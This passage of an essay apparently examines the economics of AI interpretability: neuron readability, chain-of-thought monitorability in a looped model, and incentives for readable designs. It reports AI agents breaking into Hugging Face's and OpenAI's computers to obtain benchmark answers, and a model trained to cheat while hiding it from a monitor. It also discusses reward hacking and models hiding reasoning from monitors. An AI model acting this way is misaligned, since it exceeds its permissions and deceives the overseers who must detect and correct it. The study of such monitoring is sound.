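All these designs are based on the assumption that ordinary networks are tangled. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that spread widely in October 2026, argues that they mostly aren't. Cammarata had earlier helped find some of the best-known evidence for superposition while at OpenAI. One famous example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both.

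Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining that model. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep networks learn, and 99% to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than packing in more unrelated concepts, as the superposition theory suggests they should.

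The evidence for language models is less complete. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, Cammarata looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations. About 90% of these had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures had developed from a single idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

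By contrast, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Part of the difference comes from better tools and newer models, but the percentages also depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the researchers include. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis. The earlier Anthropic experiment had also gone wrong in the weak activations.

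Goodfire has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells tools for inspecting ordinary models. OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But the argument undermines the case for sparse autoencoders, which Goodfire used in its work for Rakuten and on Olmo's data.

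*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also reports several sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Cammarata's claim about neurons and Hilton's estimate could both be right, because identifying what individual neurons do doesn't explain how they work together.

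A more detailed reply concerns how many neurons a model needs. In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published a technical paper that tested one open model by keeping only the most active neurons in each layer. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of the model chosen for each token raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

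At 320 neurons per layer, a 40-layer model would use 12,800 neurons for each token, or 1.28 million activations in a 100-token answer. Nobody could read them all, even if every neuron had an accurate name. Elhage and colleagues likewise wrote in 2022 that understanding each of GPT-3's millions of neurons wouldn't make the whole model understandable without some way to summarise them. Cammarata expects AI agents to run much of this research, which would replace staff time with computing, but the agents' explanations would need checking too.

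If Cammarata is right, a developer has little reason to pay 100 times as much for a weight-sparse model, because it could study the neurons of the model it already sells. Guide Labs would have to show that its built-in concepts give more reliable control than switching ordinary neurons on and off. Readability might improve as a side effect of work on performance, as it did when Cammarata retrained the image model. But he would have to explain Anthropic's result, in which limiting the spread of concepts across neurons reduced performance as much as shrinking the model by 30% to 50%. Adding LayerNorm restored that performance. It may have done so by letting superposition back in, as Elhage and colleagues suspect, or partly by making the network easier to train, which was why they added it.

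## GPT-6 Astra and the cost of written reasoning

The readable text that developers rely on most is chain of thought, which a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. It came from work on performance, whereas OpenAI's sparse-model team and Guide Labs set out to make language models readable. As long as models needed chain of thought to solve hard problems, its readability added no cost. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, needs it less than earlier models did.

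### Why models write out their reasoning

To work out 47 × 36, a language model using chain of thought can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then read both numbers back and add them to get 1,692. Without chain of thought, it has to answer in one go. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares chain of thought to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem, and credits it with most of the progress in reasoning over the past two years.

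The model needs such notes because a transformer processes each token through its layers only once, from first to last. Later tokens can use a result from an earlier token, but only in layers above the one that produced it. To send a result from the last layer back to the first, the model has to write it down as a token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several rival developers, therefore argues that any long series of dependent steps must pass through the written text.

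Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the company's first convincing results in teaching models to reason to mid-2023. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed, and the models learned to produce useful reasoning of their own. They reasoned in ordinary language because they had learned from ordinary text. In a 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, called this luck, since a model could in principle reason in lists of numbers instead.

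The text soon proved useful for finding faults. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one AI model read another's reasoning during coding tasks to look for reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing the task properly. Reading the reasoning could work far better than watching only actions and outputs, and the reader could be a weaker model than the one it checked.

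However, a model's chain of thought can leave out something that influenced its answer, or justify a decision the model has already made. Similarly, the explanations from Nvidia's driving model didn't always match the car's path. Written reasoning is most trustworthy on tasks too long for the model to do without it, so its value falls as models become able to do longer tasks without it.

### Counting layers, loops and tokens

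Recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of a model's layers several times before the model writes its next token. Imagine a model with 60 layers and a problem that takes 6,000 steps in a row, one for each pass through a layer. These figures are invented:

| Design | Passes per token | Tokens needed, including the answer | Tokens of readable notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer runs once | 60 | 100 | 99 |
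| 20 of the layers run four times | 120 | 50 | 49 |
| Every layer runs ten times | 600 | 10 | 9 |
| Every layer runs 100 times | 6,000 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, 40 layers run once and 20 run four times, for a total of 40 + 80 = 120 passes. The model can do twice as much computation per token, so it needs about half as much written reasoning. In the last row, the model has the same 60 layers as in the first, but the only readable output is the answer.

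Every row uses 6,000 passes, so looping doesn't reduce computation by this measure. The commercial gain comes from differences it doesn't capture. The second model has the depth of a 120-layer model but stores only 60 layers, so it needs less memory. It may also waste less work, because a loop passes on all of the thousands of activations, whereas picking a single token discards most of the information in them.

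If that let the second model finish in 40 tokens instead of 50, it would need 4,800 passes, a fifth fewer than the ordinary model. A company that spends $100 million a year running its models would save $20 million, assuming its costs fell in proportion. The readable notes would shrink from 99 tokens to 39.

### What OpenAI changed, and what its tests found

Two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model, citing a person who knew about its development. Hashim says the technique is attractive because it gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, adds that lower computing costs are valuable when many businesses are complaining about the price of the best models. Neither gives a figure for the saving.

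OpenAI didn't deny using the method. According to Kahn, its researchers called the alarm over the report needless, because the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) reports that OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company didn't intend this.

Astra was much stronger than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in some respects. Raschka (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of logic puzzles and generalisation, while Sol scored 7.8%. Astra's lead was much smaller on an independent index of coding tasks. We can't tell from these scores how much the loops contributed, because OpenAI changed other things between the two models.

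OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. It described the tests in Astra's system card, the safety report published with the model. In one set of tests, an AI monitor tried to detect misbehaviour by reading only the model's reasoning. The monitor caught less of Astra's misbehaviour than of earlier models', although the results barely changed in some individual tests.

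Another test measured controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't change its reasoning on request probably can't make it look harmless to a monitor either. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

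Other results were less alarming. Monitors given Astra's actions as well as its reasoning still worked reliably, and OpenAI uses such monitors in practice. The company also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed to write down to complete a task.

But the range of tasks that need no written reasoning seems to have grown. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve maths problems without written reasoning that would take a person about half an hour, well above the trend for earlier GPT models. It warned that the estimate might be too high because some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI wrote that if later models brought similar declines, it would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

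### The fear of a precedent

Some of the first reactions were severe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

Several experts in Kahn's account worried more about what other companies would do next than about Astra itself. If a leading developer sells a looped model, its rivals have a reason to copy the technique and extend it. They can easily raise the number of loops a little at a time, and each increase could improve performance or lower costs without seeming to be the one that made the reasoning unreadable. Hashim reports that some researchers therefore object to giving up any readability for performance.

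Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's model from 2023. If GPT-4 had 60 layers, like the model in the table, Astra could match the second row but not the third. It would then still have to write down most of a long calculation, so the reply is a good answer to anyone who thought Astra reasoned without writing anything down. It doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than Sol, which is the relevant comparison for the decline in OpenAI's tests. The reply also doesn't cover other companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, answered that they might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

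Pachocki also said that monitoring would get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and set them out a few days later in *An Alien Mind* (2026):

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages during training, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
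- Better pretraining, the first stage of training, makes models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

The third reason is the most awkward commercially, because a developer can choose not to use loops but can hardly stop improving its pretraining.

### The November study

In November, OpenAI followed this up with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). The paper examines how pretraining, architecture and later training affect what a model can do without written reasoning and how controllable its reasoning is. Pachocki and colleagues call both imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor.

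They found that models reason better without notes when their perplexity is lower. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average log of the probability given to each correct token)

If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. A model with lower perplexity is probably better at unwritten reasoning, because good prediction sometimes requires working something out. The surest way to predict what follows "47 × 36 =" is to do the multiplication, and a model that can do it in one go doesn't need to write down the partial products, 1,410 and 282.

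Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without notes, so OpenAI's own research partly supports the critics' worry about loops. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models could make reasoning more controllable. Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as developers scale them up.

The dispute is now about how much of Astra's change came from better pretraining and how much from its architecture. In a December forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are strongly correlated, and argues that looped designs can add a further gain.

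The only available figures come from Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, so they need caution. According to the summary, an internal OpenAI model can, without visible reasoning, do tasks that take a person 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50 minutes. OpenAI also reportedly fitted its trend line to data that included Astra, which makes Astra look normal. When the line is refitted to earlier models only, Astra is about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark. If that is right, perplexity alone doesn't explain Astra. Loops are an obvious possible cause, but other changes in training could also explain the gap.

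The UK's AI Security Institute, which has been testing leading models before release, has also reported the trend that OpenAI describes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The institute is part of the British government and sells no models, so it has less reason than OpenAI to blame the decline on general progress.

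### Paying for longer reasoning

A developer can buy back some readability by making a model write more. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests for this, and the paper behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by

share of misbehaviour caught × share of good behaviour cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of good behaviour scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears no good behaviour. OpenAI's researchers found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. They also found that a smaller model thinking for longer could be as capable as a larger model thinking briefly, and that the smaller model's reasoning was easier to follow.

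The disadvantage is that the smaller model can need more computing in total. The work for each token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters, so an invented comparison might look like this:

| | Parameters | Tokens per answer | Relative computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, brief reasoning | 200 billion | 1,000 | 100 |
| Smaller model, long reasoning | 50 billion | 6,000 | 150 |

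A company that spends $100 million a year on the larger model would pay another $50 million for the smaller, more readable one, and its customers would probably wait longer for answers. If the smaller model could match the larger one with 3,000 tokens, it would cost a quarter less, so a developer has to measure the cost of readability for its own models and tasks. An extra $50 million a year would be worth paying only if readability saved an enormous amount on debugging, or if the developer expected a serious incident that better monitoring could prevent.

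But commercial pressure usually favours shorter reasoning, because every written token costs money. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested whether further training could restore the completeness and clarity that reasoning lost when it was shortened. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to reach correct answers with less text. An AI judge rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether it contained all the steps and a person could understand it. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

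They then rewarded reasoning that helps to predict the answer. For each question, the model produces several pieces of reasoning, each with its own answer. Apart from an adjustment for length, the reward is

log(probability of the answer after its own reasoning) − log(average probability of that answer after each piece of reasoning)

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and an average probability of 0.4 across all the reasoning texts, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. Reasoning that consists only of a promise to think carefully fits any answer equally well, so its reward is zero. A penalty discourages the model from changing which answers follow from a given text, which helps the words keep their ordinary meaning. The training doesn't use any monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor's criteria.

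This recovered part of the lost readability and kept most of the savings:

| Test | Lost readability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

If shortening the reasoning had saved a company $10 million a year, and cost were proportional to length, the company would give up about $2 million of those savings to recover a little over half of the lost readability on science questions. On mathematics, it would give up $2.75 million to recover less than a quarter. The repair training used other science questions from the same collection, so the weaker result on mathematics suggests that the repair carries over only partly to new subjects.

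A harder test used a small coding model that Anwar and colleagues had trained to cheat on its tasks without mentioning it. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning, without requiring it to be informative, raised the share of cheating caught to only 3.9%. The new training improved detection, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating.

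These experiments repaired damage from training. They didn't involve a looped model, and a model that can solve a problem without notes may have little written reasoning to restore. The method might still make any notes it writes more informative. Anwar and colleagues also trained models that nobody had deliberately damaged, and monitors became better at predicting those models' unsafe behaviour.

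### What the Hugging Face investigation gained

The best-known benefit of written reasoning came from an incident in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and into some of OpenAI's own. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes an operation lasting several days. According to Mills, the agents were trying to get the answers to a benchmark test.

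Investigators from OpenAI and outside organisations used the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that they had few other ways to do so. Greenblatt, who worked on the outside investigation, said it relied heavily on the written reasoning and would have been much weaker without it.

A log of actions can show that an agent opened a file on someone else's computer, but the fix depends on why the agent opened it. If it mistook the computer for part of its test environment, engineers need to mark the boundary more clearly. If it knew the computer was outside the test environment and carried on, they need to change its training.

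No one has put a price on the investigation's benefits. Some went to Hugging Face, and some to other developers, who could learn from the findings without paying for them. OpenAI bears the whole cost of keeping its models' reasoning readable, but others share the benefit, so its own accounts understate the value.

The readable text did not stop the attack either. Hashim reports that many people thought OpenAI could have intervened much sooner if it had monitored the reasoning better. The agents did too much for people to follow, so another AI model would have had to read the text. Baker and colleagues had already shown that a weaker model could do this kind of work. At the $0.25 per million tokens assumed earlier for a small model, reading 10 billion tokens would cost $2,500. On these figures, reading the text is cheap compared with the performance or computing a developer gives up to keep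 it informative. OpenAI has said it is now investing heavily in monitoring chains of thought as they appear.

### Why customers don't see the reasoning

OpenAI has hidden the full chain of thought from customers since o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Pachocki gives two reasons, and the main one was to protect the text from pressure during training. If customers could read it, OpenAI would have to answer for anything rude, wrong or embarrassing in it, and would be tempted to train the model to write more presentable reasoning. The text might then look better but match the model's behaviour less closely.

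The second reason was to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Worked reasoning is especially valuable for this because a rival that sees the two smaller multiplications behind "1,692", and not only the answer, can teach its model the method. Collecting such texts on thousands of hard problems could cost far less than the reinforcement learning that produced them. Beaudouin and colleagues listed trade secrets among the costs of explanation, and the written reasoning is itself a trade secret in this case.

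Pachocki calls distillation the secondary reason. Outsiders can't check which reason mattered more, because both led OpenAI to hide the reasoning, which also protects its business. Either way, the customer loses most of the direct benefit of the reasoning. A bank that builds a service on Astra can't read the full reasoning to find out why the model gave a borrower bad advice, so it has to test the model from outside or ask OpenAI for help.

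Regulators may see somewhat more. In the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Pachocki and others asked developers to measure how monitorable their models are and report the results. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, such a report goes to the EU's AI Office. A developer can meet such a duty with test results, without showing its rivals the reasoning itself.

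## What pushes developers towards or away from readable designs

OpenAI released Astra even though it had found in its own tests that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Whether a rival would do the same depends on how many customers it would lose by withholding a model like this, and on who pays when an unreadable model does harm.

### Two firms and one choice

In a hypothetical example where all figures are invented, two AI developers compete in a market worth $200 million a year in profit. Each can keep its model readable or switch to an opaque design that performs better. Readability saves a firm $10 million a year in debugging. If both firms make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one switches, its better performance wins it 70% of the market.

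If its rival's design is readable, a firm makes $110 million by keeping its own readable and $140 million by going opaque. If its rival's design is opaque, the firm makes $70 million by staying readable and $100 million by going opaque. Going opaque earns $30 million more in both cases, so both firms do it. In this prisoner's dilemma, each firm ends up making $100 million, $10 million less than if both had stayed readable.

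The dilemma disappears if a firm that alone chose an opaque model would win less than 55% of the market. The extra sales then wouldn't make up for the lost debugging savings, so both firms would keep their models readable. Such a small advantage is more plausible for tabular data, where glass-box models lose little accuracy, than for language models, where OpenAI's weight-sparse designs need at least 100 times as much computing as ordinary ones.

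Buyers can also reverse the result. Suppose that customers who bring in 30% of the profit choose a readable product whenever one is on sale, and settle for an opaque one only if they have no alternative. Or suppose that an opaque model does $50 million more harm to outsiders each year than a readable one, and courts make its owner pay for all of it. The table shows one firm's annual profit, in millions of dollars:

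| Situation | Firm's choice | Rival is readable | Rival is opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pressure | Readable | 110 | 70 |
| | Opaque | **140** | **100** |
| 30% of buyers prefer readability | Readable | **110** | **112** |
| | Opaque | 98 | 100 |
| Full liability for the extra harm | Readable | **110** | **70** |
| | Opaque | 90 | 50 |

Keeping a design readable pays once such buyers account for more than about 21% of the profit, or once the firm has to bear more than 60% of the extra harm.

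But liability gives firms a reason to prevent harm in whatever way costs least, and that may not be readability. If $5 million of testing would prevent $40 million of the damage, an opaque firm would pay $15 million a year, $5 million for testing and $10 million for the remaining damage. That is less than the $30 million it gains by switching to an opaque design, so both firms would choose opaque designs and test them.

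### When full explanations backfire

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, built a more detailed model of two competing firms. The firms sell the same kind of AI product, such as loans that an algorithm approves. What a customer gets from a firm is

value = V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

V is the product's base value to the customer, q is its quality, θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the value lost when an explanation doesn't suit the customer. In that term, x is the kind of explanation the customer needs and e is the kind the firm gives, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, one lender might say that an applicant's salary was $4,000 below average, and another that a raise of $5,000 would have improved the odds. t is how much a mismatch matters, and ξ is how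 much the firm explains, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

Take a customer at 0.2 on the scale, with firm A at 0, firm B at 1, and t at $100 (again invented):

| Amount explained (ξ) | Mismatch cost at A | Mismatch cost at B | Extra that A can charge this customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| 0.5 | $10 | $40 | $30 |
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When both firms give full explanations, either one suits the customer equally well, so they have to compete on price. If the government requires full explanations from both, prices can fall too low to cover the cost of quality. The firms then leave the market and customers get no product, so a well-meant rule "may actually make everyone worse off".

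Without any rule, if customers choose mainly by explanation and the firms use different methods, both firms settle on

ξ = 1 − 1 / (36βt)

where β is the cost of quality. If β × t is 0.5, they explain about 94%. They hold back the rest even though explaining costs them nothing in this model, because the remaining mismatch protects their prices.

Mohammadi and colleagues find that requiring explanations generally makes society better off than leaving them optional, provided the government picks the right level, but that demanding too much does harm. When customers care little about explanations, a mandate adds nothing, because explaining doesn't affect profits and firms are willing to do it anyway. When customers care a lot and explaining is optional, only the firm with the better product explains, so a weaker firm couldn't use explanations to catch up.

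The model's assumptions limit how far it applies to readable designs. It assumes that explanations cost nothing, because methods like SHAP are open source, and that they never reduce accuracy, citing Rudin. It also assumes that customers always prefer more explanation, that every customer buys from one of the two firms, and that no one besides the firms and their customers is harmed. For a developer of language models, the main drawbacks of readability are lost performance and extra computing, and the model leaves both out. It also isn't based on data. Its most useful result is that a firm may withhold some explanation even when explaining costs nothing.

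### Secrecy as the product

Mohammadi and colleagues left trade secrets out of their analysis because they knew of no case in which explanations had exposed a company's secrets. Rudin argues that some companies depend entirely on secrecy to make money, with COMPAS as the main example. Courts pay for COMPAS scores because they can't calculate them themselves. A clerk could apply Rudin's three-rule alternative from memory, and Rudin sees no obvious way to make money from it.

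This also explains why no rival has driven COMPAS out of the market. A company that offers the same quality for less normally takes the customers, but here the cheaper product is a rule that anyone can copy. A company would have to pay to find, test and promote the rule and would then earn almost nothing from it, so it has little reason to do so. A university or a state government could pay for that work instead.

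Vendors can reply that secrecy stops people from gaming the score. Rudin answers that if a score uses the right factors, people who try to improve their score should also improve what it measures. This works for someone who improves their score by avoiding further arrests, but less well for fraud detection, where criminals who know the rules can change their habits and keep committing fraud.

A company that wants to keep its model secret has a reason not to publish it, but not quite a reason to make it opaque. It can keep a readable model private and still read it to find faults, much as OpenAI reads its models' reasoning but hides it from customers. People outside the company then lose the chance to examine the model themselves.

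Rudin has suggested two rules to change this. The stricter one would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well. The milder one would make anyone who introduces an opaque model report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem. The milder rule seems more practical, because somebody would have to build the readable model and buyers would see how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by choosing it. But a vendor that wanted to keep its model secret would have no reason to build a good readable one, so someone independent would need to check the comparison.

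### What Anthropic said and what it has sold

In the 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that will pay more for decisions that come with an explanation. In an interview that year at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he said that the work had no commercial value for the first four years and that such value was only just coming into view (CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

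The statements don't contradict each other, since one is about the past and the other about the future. But each suited its purpose. The interviewer had asked for evidence that Anthropic's mission was more than marketing, and unprofitable research was a good answer. The essay urged rival companies to invest more, and gave the prospect of Anthropic having this advantage as a reason.

Amodei's record supports his statement about the past better than his prediction of a unique advantage. Anthropic paid a team for years during what he called "fierce commercial competition", and says it published all the work so that others could benefit. Those actions required sacrifice, so they are better evidence than words. But publishing also makes a unique advantage harder to get, because rivals can read the papers. Anthropic would have to rely on its staff's experience and its access to its own models.

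Since then, the clearest commercial return has come from Anthropic's probe-based safeguard against misuse, which lowers running costs but isn't something customers buy to get explanations. Fixing the fault that made Claude answer in Russian was also useful, though Anthropic did not estimate what the fix was worth. No product seems to have appeared that wins customers in regulated industries because it can explain its decisions.

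One reason may be that the market is smaller than Amodei suggested. His essay cites mortgages as a case where opacity is "literally a legal blocker". But American law doesn't forbid opaque models, and many lenders already use boosted trees. To win their business, Anthropic would have to offer, at a reasonable price, a language model whose explanations were more defensible than the ones lenders give now.

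Amodei doesn't want governments to create demand for interpretability by requiring companies to inspect their models' internals, at least for now, because the methods are too immature for a law to specify. He would rather governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Disclosure would make it easier for buyers to compare developers, but it wouldn't require developers to find out more about their models than they already do.

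### The market for inspection tools

Investors have put a total of $209 million into Goodfire, the company that built Rakuten's detector, according to Torrence of Bloomberg. Goodfire raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, from investors including Anthropic, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026)).

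OpenAI then considered buying Goodfire for more than four times that valuation. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand the summer's security breaches. According to a summary of that report in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. A sale to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, would presumably have earned Anthropic a profit on its Goodfire shares.

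These sums reflect what investors and one large developer hope interpretability will be worth, but they are weak evidence of what customers pay now. At $1,000 per user per month, Goodfire's Silico platform would need more than 8,000 users to bring in $100 million a year. OpenAI may also have wanted the researchers more than the product, or wanted to keep them from competitors.

Goodfire mostly sells ways to repair models and to make discoveries by studying them. Its announcement of the February funding, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, says the company halved a language model's hallucinations (confident false statements) by using interpretability during training. It also says Goodfire found a new class of biological markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by studying a model built by the company Prima Mente. The announcement names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc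 Institute, a biology research centre, as partners, but gives no revenue figures.

The break-even calculation leaves out the return from discovery work, where the customer pays for knowledge the model has picked up rather than for a better model. If a marker led to a useful test, the income could be much larger than any savings on debugging. Goodfire also offers to build readable designs, inviting organisations to commission "custom, interpretable, frontier models", but the announcement doesn't name a buyer for one.

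In November 2026, OpenAI and Goodfire agreed to work together without a purchase. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, using the company's platform to monitor and debug training runs. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If so, it is the best sign so far of commercial demand from a leading developer, but OpenAI wants help inspecting models it has already designed, and the agreement doesn't commit it to a more readable design.

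### Do business buyers pay for explanations?

Mohammadi and colleagues cite a market-research firm that valued the explainable AI market at $4.4 billion in 2021 and expected it to reach $21 billion by 2030. These totals don't show what buyers would pay for explanations alone, because a bank might buy the software to satisfy a regulator or debug a model, or might get it bundled with another product.

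Some of the demand comes from the law. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the duty to give borrowers reasons pushed the credit bureaus Experian and Equifax to develop AI models that produce clearer explanations. Where companies have more freedom, their explanations can be thin. In one example in the paper, Facebook lists three reasons for showing someone an advertisement, though its system probably uses dozens of facts about the person. Google's search page gives only "your current search terms". Neither company seems to think a fuller explanation would bring in more money, though both may also worry about privacy or secrecy.

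The evidence from sales is weak, because neither LinkedIn nor Stripe has reported what its explanations add on their own. A convincing test would be to offer similar businesses the same model with and without explanations, at several prices, and see what they chose.

Buyers can also rely on a product's track record, which is cheaper than paying for a readable design. Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, has argued that people aren't very good at explaining their own decisions either, and that watching a system's outputs over time is a better way to judge it. A company that processes a million invoices can measure the system's error rate within weeks. The argument is much weaker when mistakes are rare and catastrophic, or when a system behaves differently when nobody is checking. Buyers in those situations have the best reason to pay for readability, but they are probably a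 small part of the market.

### Audits that mostly examine testing

Competition can sometimes push developers of frontier models towards more openness. After Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, Altman made the same promise for OpenAI in September 2026. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot programme as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz agrees, though he praises the choice of evaluators.

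OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire and three research groups that evaluate AI systems. Their tasks bear on readability to different degrees:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Connection with readability |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | The model's internals during training | Direct, but mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' control | One of four questions is whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable |
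| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, in a later assessment, its monitoring | Shows how well monitors work, whatever the design |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | None directly |

Apollo's question matters most here, because a model that writes down less of its reasoning should do worse on it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but it can't ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. A bad result could therefore embarrass OpenAI, though nothing in these terms would oblige it to change the model. Transluce has only six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

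OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. A readable model might make an audit quicker and cheaper, but a developer could presumably also pass with an opaque model and thorough tests, as makers of opaque medical devices can with the FDA. The standards would reward readability only if they required developers to report how much of a model's behaviour they can explain.

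Bills in the US Congress also favour testing. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would set up government evaluations and let officials block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Developers would then pay for some of the harm, as in the example of the two firms, and would choose whichever safeguard prevented the most damage per dollar. They would have more reason to choose readable designs if readability caught faults that tests miss, or helped them show in court that they had taken reasonable care.

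### Shared limits

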